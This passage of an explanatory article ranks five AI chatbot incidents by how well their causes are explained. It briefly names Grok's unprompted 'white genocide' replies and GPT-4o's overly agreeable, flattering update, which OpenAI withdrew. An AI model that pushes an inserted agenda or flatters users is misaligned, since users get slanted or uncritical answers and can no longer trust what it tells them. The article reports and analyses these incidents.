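| 2 | Grok's "white genocide" replies | Public replies to many users, and xAI's statement with a time and a mechanism | No personal state needed |
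| 3 | Agreeable GPT-4o | OpenAI's review of the training, and its withdrawal of the update | Memory made it worse "in some cases" |
| 4 | The high school greeting | A short statement from OpenAI that fits the reports | Saved memories probably supplied the question |
| 5 | Swearing | Rough timing and users' impressions; OpenAI declined to comment | Unknown |

GPT-4o would drop to fourth if the ranking covered only the role of memory, because the greeting at least contained a detail that looks personal. Grok could reasonably rank first for anyone who gives more weight to publicly visible evidence. The swearing would stay last in both cases.

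None of the explanations for these five incidents is based on an outsider's controlled comparison of accounts. The Lancaster study comes closest, but it tested how ChatGPT responds to hostility, not why it started swearing in August. Outsiders would have needed hundreds or thousands of runs to test the goblin incident, and the Grok replies stopped within hours. The swearing has the weakest explanation, yet it was the easiest incident for ordinary users to test, because it was common enough for several people in one office to notice and continued for at least a couple of weeks.
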